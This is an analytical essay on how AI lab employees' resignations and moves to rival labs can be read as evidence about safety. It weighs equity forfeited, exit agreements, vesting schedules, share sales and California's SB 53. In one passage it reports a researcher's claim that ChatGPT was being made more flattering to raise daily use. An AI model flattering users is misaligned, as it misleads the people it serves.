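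Equity can discourage criticism even without an agreement, because an employee who exposes wrongdoing may lower the value of their own shares. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) looked for this effect in companies accused of misreporting their finances. While misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than similar companies did, and more than they themselves did in other years. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were also less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

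The findings are consistent with managers using options to buy silence, but they do not prove it. A company that is inflating its results may also find options an unusually attractive way to pay people, and employees who own more of a company may be slower to believe that anything is wrong. In each case, an outsider would hear less from employees. The former OpenAI staff whom the company released in 2024 were in a similar position if they still held shares, since damaging OpenAI would also have reduced their own wealth.

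### Exit terms and the law in 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual, according to a company statement quoted by Quartz. Piper said the people with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Their silence about OpenAI is therefore less informative than that of an ordinary former employee. The release did not cover confidentiality agreements.

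Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that they had been standard in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but that the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise safety concerns. He also said some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but a reader who had seen some of the agreements said they plainly required secrecy. McCandlish then clarified that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and said it would continue to honour mutual ones.

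Less is public about Google DeepMind's terms. One former OpenAI employee who had also worked for Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, reported signing a time-limited non-solicitation clause there but never a non-disparagement agreement with anyone. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, such as a report to a regulator about a danger to health or safety.

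According to LawAI, OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade US lawmakers that AI employees needed protection of their own, which led to a proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. California acted sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended clear whistleblower protections to make AI companies more transparent. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

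SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to block certain reports and from retaliating against the employees who make them. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A danger can qualify even if no other law forbids it, which partly addresses the complaint in the June 2024 letter. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

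The act protects employees who report a problem to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate or correct it. It gives no similar protection to employees who go to a newspaper. A researcher who found security failings like those Saunders described might now be able to report them to the attorney general, particularly if the failings broke the safety framework that the act requires large developers to publish and follow. The public might still hear nothing specific, because the annual summary of such reports that the attorney general must publish from 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated. A rise in the total could mean either that the labs are behaving worse or that their employees are less afraid to report.

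## Moves to rival labs: Jan Leike in 2024 and Meta's hires in 2025

Jan Leike led the Superalignment team with Sutskever while Saunders worked there. Unlike Saunders, he criticised OpenAI before the company had promised not to take away former employees' equity. Leike announced his departure in mid-May 2024 with the words "I resigned" and gave his reasons in a thread on 17 May, the day after he left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives with similar worries about safety had founded, according to Fortune (2024).

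The blogger thezvi reprinted the whole thread in *OpenAI: Exodus*. Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, the processing power needed to train and test models.

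The complaint about compute comes closest to describing an internal problem, because OpenAI had made a measurable promise. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work, for use over four years. Thezvi concluded from the shortage that OpenAI had broken this pledge. But Leike's thread doesn't mention the pledge, and OpenAI could have given the team little compute in the first year and still kept it. An outsider would need the team's allocation records to know whether OpenAI broke it. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Zack Stein-Perlman pointed out that the pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the total by 2027.

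Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, left the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, which was nearly the opposite of Leike's account. Sutskever lost nothing by praising OpenAI, and he had a mutual non-disparagement agreement with the company, so his praise is weak evidence against Leike's account. On the day Leike posted his thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved their team and would fold its work into other research.

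### Net cost

The net cost of a resignation, or loss minus gain, can be negative. For example, a researcher who forfeits $4 million of unvested equity and receives a $6 million grant from a rival has a net cost of −$2 million, or a gain of $2 million.

The calculation also depends on how long the researcher stays in the new job. If the old equity would have vested evenly over two years and the new grant vests evenly over four, the researcher has $1.5 million after one year instead of $2 million, and $3 million after two years instead of $4 million. Ignoring further grants and changes in share prices, the move pays off only after two years and eight months. Someone who expects to leave sooner is making a financial sacrifice, even though the new grant is larger.

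The value of Leike's equity in OpenAI and Anthropic is not public. By resigning from OpenAI, he lost any unvested equity and his position as an executive and head of alignment at the lab he had once thought the best place for his research. He gained a job in the same field at a lab that also had advanced models, and presumably a new equity grant. Anthropic's rise since then has probably made that grant very valuable, but he could not have known this in May 2024. When he made the decision, the move may have left him worse off overall, better off or about the same.

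By criticizing OpenAI publicly, Leike also put his vested equity at risk, and after about three years at the company he had probably vested a good deal. It is unclear whether he had signed the exit agreement, but the risk existed either way. Altman did not publicly promise to leave vested equity alone until 18 May, the day after Leike's thread. The risk may have been smaller for Leike than for Kokotajlo, because punishing such a prominent researcher would have embarrassed OpenAI, and Piper's article exposed the exit terms on the day of the thread. Even so, he could have moved to Anthropic without saying anything, which would have been safer.

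### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new laboratory for superintelligence, or AI more capable than any human. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company had offered dozens of leading researchers pay packages of seven to nine figures. Some agreed to join. Altman said that Meta's $100 million offers had failed to lure OpenAI's staff, but Meta soon hired four of his researchers, as Gurman and Wagner reported in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (2025). Sternlicht concluded in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (2025) that Altman had been at least partly wrong.

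Wired reported that Meta offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, according to The Decoder (2025). At least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees. The first year's stock vested immediately, according to OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, so recruits did not have the usual wait to own it. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta also offered to compensate recruits for equity they would forfeit by leaving their old employers. A recruit on those terms could give up millions in unvested shares and be fully compensated for them, on top of the new pay.

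Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the statements about the figures false and said people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. ACS, Australia's professional society for computing, reported that none of the people with $300 million packages was thought to have come from OpenAI. An offer to an OpenAI employee is therefore not evidence that anyone left OpenAI for that amount.

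Meta made its largest reported offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) put its maximum value at $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch refused, and none of the colleagues Meta approached left either. According to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025), Stone said Meta had made offers to only a handful of people there and that, although one was sizeable, "the details are off". Another researcher, Matt Deitke, reportedly accepted $250 million after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, intervened personally, according to Oneindia.

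Even if the true sums were a tenth of those reported, they would explain why a contented researcher might leave OpenAI. Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that some of Meta's recruits soon left, a few of them for OpenAI. An outsider who treated each departure as a complaint would have counted these moves first against OpenAI and then against Meta.

### Refusing money and leaving the industry

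A researcher who turns down a large offer also gives up money. One OpenAI employee told Wired that Meta's sum was "about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta". Economists call this a reservation price, the lowest pay for which a person would take a job. A reservation price of around $100 million means the employee either valued working at OpenAI very highly or strongly disliked the idea of working at Meta. Other employees doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta.

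When people who know a lab well turn down offers to leave, that is some evidence that they see nothing intolerable inside it, but they may simply expect its shares to rise. Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines and presumably had a large stake in it. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gave the company's valuation as $12 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $600 million on paper, so turning down $1.5 billion to keep it would cost much less than $1.5 billion.

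Tulloch moved to Meta in October 2025, about two months after the press reported that he had turned it down, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement*. Meta may have improved its terms, or he may have lost confidence in the start-up. By May 2026 Thinking Machines had lost a third of its founding team to rivals, some of them as early employees were receiving their first portion of equity, according to *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). People who wait for a vesting date before leaving give up less, so their departures are less informative.

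Anthropic's 80% retention rate can't show how many of its staff turned Meta down, because SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, published the figure on 20 May 2025, before most of Meta's hiring campaign. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* treats the rate as notable because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not match Meta's pay.

High pay also makes leaving the industry more expensive. The researcher with $4 million of unvested equity and a $6 million offer from a rival might instead join a nonprofit that offers no equity. They would then lose $4 million compared with staying, but $6 million compared with taking the rival's offer. An outsider who knows only about the forfeited equity would underestimate the sacrifice. Labs can increase that sacrifice by paying people to stay. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are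 losing engineers to Anthropic*, OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more when they considered joining Sutskever's start-up.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 with plans to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Benton probably gave up more than someone who moves to a rival lab. But Benton's argument concerns the whole industry, so Leike's complaint about OpenAI is more useful to an outsider who wants to know about a particular lab.

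The pay war has also made it less risky for some people to criticise a lab while still working there. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that scarce researchers with favourable vesting schedules had great leverage over their employers and often challenged them in public. A researcher whom every rival wants to hire has less to fear from dismissal. Such researchers can speak out instead of resigning, so staying does not mean that they approve of what the lab is doing.

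### How far to discount Leike's criticism

Leike's new job gave him a reason to criticise OpenAI. If he received Anthropic equity, he would benefit when talented researchers and safety-conscious customers chose Anthropic over OpenAI. The criticism also made his move look principled. An outsider would have good reason to be wary if they had heard only that a senior researcher left one lab for another and then called the first one careless.

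But Leike had led OpenAI's alignment research, and Anthropic would very likely have wanted him even if he had left without criticizing OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, a senior OpenAI safety researcher who had founded its model policy team, later moved to Anthropic's alignment team, and The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported the move as an ordinary change of job. Any single employee would also have had little effect on the value of Anthropic's shares, while the vested OpenAI equity that Leike risked was his own. If he still held that equity, harming OpenAI would have cost him money as well.

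Leike's choice of employer fits his stated reason for leaving. He said that he needed more support for alignment research, and he went to Anthropic, which had a reputation for valuing it. If he had gone to a company less interested in safety for much higher pay, his explanation would have been hard to believe. But the fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic was also attractive to people with no complaint about OpenAI.

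Other people's accounts help more than guesses about his motives. Before Leike explained why he left, an observer named Arthur Breitman guessed from the departures that OpenAI's priorities had shifted and that safety teams were not getting staff or computer chips. Saunders later repeated the complaint about resources in the Senate. He had worked on Leike's team, so he was in a position to know but may also have shared its grievances. Altman has since told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark supports Leike's claim that he and the leadership disagreed about priorities, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its promise about compute.

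On balance, an outsider can learn very little from Leike's move to Anthropic, and more from his decision to criticise OpenAI when he did. His equity in a rival lab is a reason to look for corroboration of his more specific claims, but not to ignore them. There is some corroboration for his claim about the shortage of resources.

### Researchers who moved in other directions

If a move from OpenAI to Anthropic counts in favor of Anthropic's safety work, a move the other way should count against it. Dylan Scandinaro, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, made that move in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, a post concerned with severe risks from its models. According to Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, Scandinaro wrote of possible "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot to do in little time, but did not criticize Anthropic in the statement.

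Scandinaro's move is compatible with several views of the two labs. A safety researcher might choose the lab that takes safety most seriously because the work will go better there, or the one that takes it least seriously because it needs the most help. Another might want to run a team instead of working on one. Without a stated complaint, an outsider can't tell which motive led to the move, so its direction is poor evidence about either lab.

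John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, gave a reason similar to Leike's but did not repeat his accusation. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus more deeply on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, according to Fortune (2025). Within about six months he had left Anthropic too, to join Murati's start-up. Outsiders who had treated his arrival as an endorsement of Anthropic would have had to decide what his departure meant, though his short stay does not show that his first explanation was insincere.

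Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. 不懂经 summarises what he told New York Magazine about how the two companies justified building ever more powerful AI. In his account, OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits, which gave it a reason to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed a story in which its competitors were evil, because if OpenAI and China were irresponsible, Anthropic had to stay in the race.

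Wu had worked at both labs, so he could compare them directly, which few critics can do. He also criticised the lab he had moved to, which makes it harder to dismiss his remarks about OpenAI as a rival's talking points. But his remarks mostly concern the reasons each company gave for racing, so an outsider could not use them to establish that either lab skipped a test or broke a commitment. Jacob Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before resigning from the industry, in his case after only four months.

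Some moves have nothing to do with safety even when the timing seems significant. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* ("Cat Wu joins OpenAI as Anthropic suffers a wave of core departures before its listing") reports that the product lead for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, left for OpenAI in early November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing. Someone who leaves just before a listing can ordinarily still sell vested shares afterwards, so leaving then is less expensive than it sounds.

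### Non-competes and counts of departures

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. Nolan reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses of six to 12 months on some AI researchers. The company kept paying their normal salaries although they had no work to do. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all such clauses.

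Paid leave makes a non-compete less harsh, but a researcher can still lose a lot during a long wait. Suppose a rival offers a researcher $6 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. A 12-month delay leaves the researcher $1.5 million behind at the end of the first year, not counting the salary they received while on leave. If the grant is for a fixed dollar amount and the rival's share price doubles during the wait, the researcher will get only half as many shares. The researcher also loses a year of work in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

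If a non-compete clause covers only competing companies, a researcher who leaves for a university or a nonprofit may avoid the waiting period. The clause therefore makes it harder to move to a rival lab, but not much harder to leave the industry. It can also delay a warning, because someone on paid leave during the waiting period is usually still an employee, with duties of confidentiality and loyalty. By the time the leave ends, they may know only about models that the lab has already replaced.

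Because individual moves are so ambiguous, an outsider might hope to learn more from the overall numbers. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. More recent figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, cover people who had left research and advanced engineering jobs at Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of these, 25% had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

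More people can move from one lab to another than back, even if employees feel the same about both. If one lab has 4,000 engineers, its rival has 1,000, and 2% of each group moves to the other every year, 80 people go one way and 20 the other, a ratio of 4 to 1. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and Google DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. Anthropic also had many more new jobs to fill for its size. By Zeki's count, its research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind.

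SignalFire and Zeki also give widely different estimates of how many people each AI company hired for every one it lost in 2025. SignalFire's figures, which OODA Loop reported, cover engineers, while Zeki's cover research and advanced engineering staff.

| Company | Hires per departure, SignalFire | Hires per departure, Zeki |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |

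The companies come in the same order in both columns, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the ratios. Part of the gap may come from how the jobs are defined and from the data. SignalFire's retention figures come from LinkedIn profiles, where people can enter wrong dates or forget to update their employer. SignalFire left Meta's AI division out of its comparison of AI labs because the division has no LinkedIn page separate from Meta's, and it also left out newer labs such as xAI. Zeki relied on public information about 20,900 people at ten companies and may have missed others. Keenable's list of publicly reported moves is much smaller, with 25 researchers between January 2025 and August 2026, and it over-represents people famous enough to make the news.

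These counts don't show why anyone left. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that some people were joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission, so even many moves to a lab known for safety may not reflect concern about safety elsewhere. Five current and former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan in 2026 that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. A researcher who leaves because the lab is falling behind has nearly the opposite complaint to Leike's, but the data would count both as departures to a rival.

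## Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig: resignations whose price is unknown, 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had led its safeguards research team, which works on reducing the risks from AI, since the team's launch in 2025. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day after two years as a researcher there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Neither announced a move to a rival.

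The Times covered both departures in one podcast episode, as the latest in a series of high-profile resignations. But Sharma and Hitzig had different complaints about different companies, so neither resignation corroborates the other.

### What the letters say and leave out

Sharma's letter to colleagues, which Hawley reprinted, is mostly about the world and himself. "The world is in peril," he wrote, from a series of interconnected crises as well as AI and bioweapons. His one complaint about Anthropic is that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and he gave no example of Anthropic giving in to the pressure.

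In the letter, Sharma also praises his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and says that he had achieved what he wanted to at the company. He had recently worked on internal transparency mechanisms meant to help Anthropic live up to its values, so he may well have known of cases where it fell short. But a researcher could write the same sentence about pressure after seeing a broken commitment or after two years of ordinary deadlines. He hoped to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry, and he said on X that he would move back to the UK and become "invisible for a period of time".

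Hitzig explained her resignation in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She worried that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand. She did not object to advertising as such, because AI is expensive to run.

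OpenAI had promised to label the ads, place them below ChatGPT's answers and keep them from influencing those answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them. She pointed out that Facebook had once promised its users votes on policy changes and then dropped them. Outsiders will be able to check part of her forecast about OpenAI by looking at the ads. She came closer to alleging an internal problem when she wrote that OpenAI was probably making ChatGPT more flattering to increase its daily users. But she presented the underlying claim, that the company optimised for daily users, as already reported by others, so her position inside the company adds little to it.

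Neither the body of Sharma's letter nor Hitzig's essay mentions equity, pay or exit terms. Harvard Kennedy School's list of topics from a later interview with Hitzig does not include her equity, though it could still have come up. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his equity vested.

A leaver's silence about how much they gave up is only weak evidence here that the loss was small. The reasoning about used cars implies that someone who had given up a fortune would want to say so, but many people dislike discussing their pay in public, and a leaver may worry that mentioning a sacrifice will look like boasting or distract from the argument.

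### Estimating the loss from length of service

An outsider who doesn't know what a resignation cost can begin to narrow it down from how long the person stayed. Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, and left about 30 months later. If his first grant vested evenly over four years, he kept 62.5% of it and lost the rest. On the same schedule, Hitzig would have kept half of hers after two years. Their actual schedules are not public, but both stayed well past a one-year vesting cliff.

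OpenAI had stopped threatening vested equity by then, and Anthropic said it never had, so the main financial loss is the unvested part.

Suppose a researcher receives a four-year grant of $8 million that vests evenly, and leaves after two years having already sold half of the vested shares. If the share price has not changed:

- $4 million has not vested, and the researcher loses it.
- $2 million is vested shares, which the researcher keeps.
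- $2 million is cash from the earlier sale, before tax.

If a researcher left with $4 million of an $8 million grant, a headline saying they "walked away from an $8 million grant" would overstate the loss by a factor of two. If the researcher had no other wealth, leaving would halve their wealth once compared with staying. Kokotajlo's would have been halved about 2.7 times if OpenAI had carried out its threat.

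The $4 million figure could be too low, because labs often give employees further grants, and those have had less time to vest. If the same researcher had received a second four-year grant, worth $4 million in total, one year before leaving, three-quarters of it would be unvested, and the total loss would be $7 million.

That figure could also be too high. Unvested equity is pay for work the researcher has not yet done, in this case $2 million a year. Someone who had meant to leave in six months loses only $1 million of the first grant by leaving now. Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, so he may have been close to leaving whatever he thought of the company's conduct. Hitzig is a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows, and an academic with a post waiting gives up less than someone with no plans.

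Donations also make the loss harder to estimate. Anthropic matched one for one the shares that employees pledged to charity, and about half of the staff took part, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026) ("After getting rich from the IPO, Anthropic's employees aren't spending?"). An employee who planned to give away most of their unvested shares would lose little personal comfort by resigning. But if the match would have applied to those shares, charities would lose twice their value, which might matter more to the employee than lost income. Whether Sharma had made such a pledge is not public.

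### Whether they could already have sold shares

Length of service also affects how much vested equity a leaver could have sold. McKay reported in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* that the company's first buyback, in 2025, was open to current and former employees with at least two years' service. They could sell up to 20% of their equity, capped at $2 million each. The researcher in the example, with $4 million of vested shares, could have sold only $800,000 worth on those terms.

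The buyback apparently took place in the spring, a few months before Sharma reached two years, so he may have left without selling anything. But he didn't need to stay to sell, because the tender offer Bloomberg Law had reported days earlier would also be open to former employees.

OpenAI's employees had sold more stock. McKay put their sales in the years before Anthropic's buyback at about $2.7 billion. According to Huxiu, more than 600 current and former staff sold another $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of up to $11 million each. Hitzig had been at OpenAI for about 20 months by then. If she was eligible to sell, she may have left with a lot of cash, but a two-year service requirement like Anthropic's would have excluded her.

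Not every company lets former employees take part in share sales. McKay notes that Scale AI, a start-up that supplies training data, was reportedly excluding them from a $150 million sale.

Someone who resigns can keep equity and still be short of cash. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months, to start a company selling training data to AI labs. He kept about $700,000 of vested shares because OpenAI had dropped its 12-month vesting cliff. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not legally sell them until OpenAI had listed on the stock market and its lock-up, the period after a listing when existing holders have agreed not to sell, had ended. The shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

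Ho also thought the labs were overvalued. He advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because he thought the shares could plausibly halve after a listing but were unlikely to double. An employee who believes this values unvested shares below the latest tender price, so an outsider who multiplies the forfeited shares by that price will overestimate what the employee thought they were giving up.

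### Cash in hand and a rising share price

Employees who can sell shares can more easily afford to leave, so more of them can go for reasons that have little to do with the lab, such as exhaustion or a wish to study poetry. But the deals that let employees sell have often come with a rising share price, which increases the value of the unvested equity they give up by leaving.

Suppose that before anyone can sell shares, 10% of seriously worried employees and 2% of contented ones resign each year without another job in the industry. The likelihood ratio for serious worry is then 5, so an outsider who thought there was a 20% chance that a particular employee was seriously worried should raise that estimate to about 56% when the employee resigns. Now suppose a tender offer gives everyone several years of living expenses, and the rates rise to 20% and 10%. The ratio falls to 2, and the same outsider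 should raise the estimate to only 33%.

A higher share price can also raise the ratio. If contented employees wait for their shares to vest and only 1% of them resign, while 10% of worried employees still do, the ratio is 10 and the credence rises to about 71%.

How a rise in the share price affects an individual depends on what they have already sold. Suppose the researcher with the $8 million grant sold $2 million of shares at the original price, and the price changed before they left. The last column compares their wealth on leaving with what they would have if they stayed the remaining two years at the new price, ignoring tax, salary and other savings.

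| Share price since the sale | Cash | Vested shares kept | Unvested shares lost | Wealth on leaving, compared with staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | $2m | $1m | $2m | 60% |
| Unchanged | $2m | $2m | $4m | 50% |
| Five times higher | $2m | $10m | $20m | 37.5% |

The dollar loss in the bottom row is ten times that in the top row. The difference is much smaller as a fraction of wealth, because the shares the researcher keeps also rise in value. A researcher who had sold nothing would keep exactly 50% in every row.

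A fivefold rise is plausible. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in the 2025 buyback to at least $350 billion in the tender offer planned when Sharma left. It reached $1.27 trillion by the close of the company's first day on the stock market that November, according to Cameron. An outsider estimating Sharma's loss should value his forfeited shares at the February price. The November price would be more than three times what they seemed to be worth when he decided to leave, before accounting for any new shares Anthropic issued in between.

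Comparing share prices directly would understate how much Anthropic's value rose, because the number of shares also grew. The price rose by less than half, from $56.09 in the 2025 buyback to $83 at the listing. The 2025 figures imply about 1.1 billion shares, and the company had about 13.4 billion after the listing.

### Anthropic's flotation

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of the company's roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million each. Many of them could live on a fraction of that for the rest of their lives.

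Anthropic had just over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 buyback, by McKay's count, so more than four in five of its September 2026 staff had joined since. On a four-year schedule, most of their first grants had yet to vest. The flotation therefore made leaving easiest for early hires, whose grants had largely vested, and more expensive for recent recruits whose shares had risen in value. If an early hire and a recent recruit resign with the same complaint, the recruit has probably given up a larger part of their wealth.

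The lock-up delays share sales even for early hires. The 10% limit on first-day sales applied to non-founder directors and officers and to current and former employees and consultants, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Together they could sell up to 315 million shares that day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February cover up to 1.3 billion shares, some of them held by others. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, and the rest come in stages over the following year.

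The first-day rule covered former employees as well as current ones, so someone who had already left didn't lose that chance to sell. Even so, a worried employee may prefer to have cash before giving up a salary. If several people resign soon after one of the release dates, an outsider should first suspect that they were waiting to sell, before suspecting a new problem inside the lab.

After the first two selling windows, Anthropic also requires most ordinary employees to sell shares through trading plans that fix the sales in advance, according to a Business Insider report that Huxiu cites. Many must wait 60 days between setting up a plan and making the first sale, twice the 30 days that the regulations require. A researcher who discovers a skipped safety test therefore can't set up a plan and get cash within days.

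Employees who sell shares may still have faith in the company. Landon Loveall, a wealth adviser, told The Information about Anthropic clients who had extreme confidence in the company but wanted to turn shares into cash quickly, according to Huxiu's summary. Their salaries and much of their savings depended on Anthropic, so selling some shares was sensible even if they expected the price to rise.

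The listing makes part of the cost of resigning easier to estimate, because anyone can look up the share price, but that cost can change quickly. By Huxiu's figures, Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November. A researcher with 100,000 unvested shares would have given up about $7.4 million by resigning at the low, and about $10.6 million by resigning five days later with the same beliefs about the lab.

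## Jacob Coxon: leaving Anthropic before any equity vested, 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before any of his equity vested. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires general abilities by learning to predict large amounts of text. He had done this work for about three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic.

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, because both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they felt they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree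 With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes later posts in which Coxon wrote that nobody should launch the "endgame" from a private company's Slack, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so no rival lab was compensating him for the equity he gave up.

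Coxon gave several interviews that week. He told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. On 9 September he told Axios about the equity he had given up. According to Gizmodo, Wired asked him why his warning had drawn attention when so many similar ones had not. The reaction astonished Gizmodo's writers, who considered the warning old news. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

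### What the grant may have been worth

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must work there for six months before any of their equity vests. He left two months short of that, so he kept none. The size of his grant is not public. The average employee holding at the listing, roughly $44 million, is a poor guide to its size because the enormous stakes of early hires raise the average.

Coxon's starting date is disputed. The Daily Caller gave it as July, according to paddo, and some critics claimed he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that people were spreading lies about Coxon's time there, possibly based on an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Coxon's own figure of four months is the best supported. He left before the vesting cliff on any of these dates, but a July start would have put him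 about four months short of it instead of two.

Suppose Coxon had a $4.8 million grant that vested evenly over four years, or $100,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. If he resigned after four months, he would lose the whole grant, while waiting until six months would let him keep $600,000 and lose $4.2 million. On this schedule, waiting for the cliff would save only an eighth of a grant of any size, so most of the cost comes from leaving at all rather than from leaving early.

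### Why he may not have waited

In the example, those two months would still have brought him $600,000 of equity, three times the normal rate, because the cliff would also have released the shares for the four months he had already worked. The cliff would have fallen in early November. When he resigned, Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, according to Nolan, so he could expect his first shares to have a public market price by about the time they vested. Someone who was unhappy at the company but in no hurry to leave would probably have stayed until they vested.

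Coxon may have thought the matter too urgent to wait another two months. If he expected events to slip out of control by the end of 2027, two months was about an eighth of the time left. But he didn't have to resign to give a warning. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development, according to Nolan. Urgency explains the resignation better if he thought people would listen more closely to someone who had quit, or if he could not bear to go on with the work. As a pretraining researcher he made models more capable, so staying two more months would have meant adding to the danger he feared.

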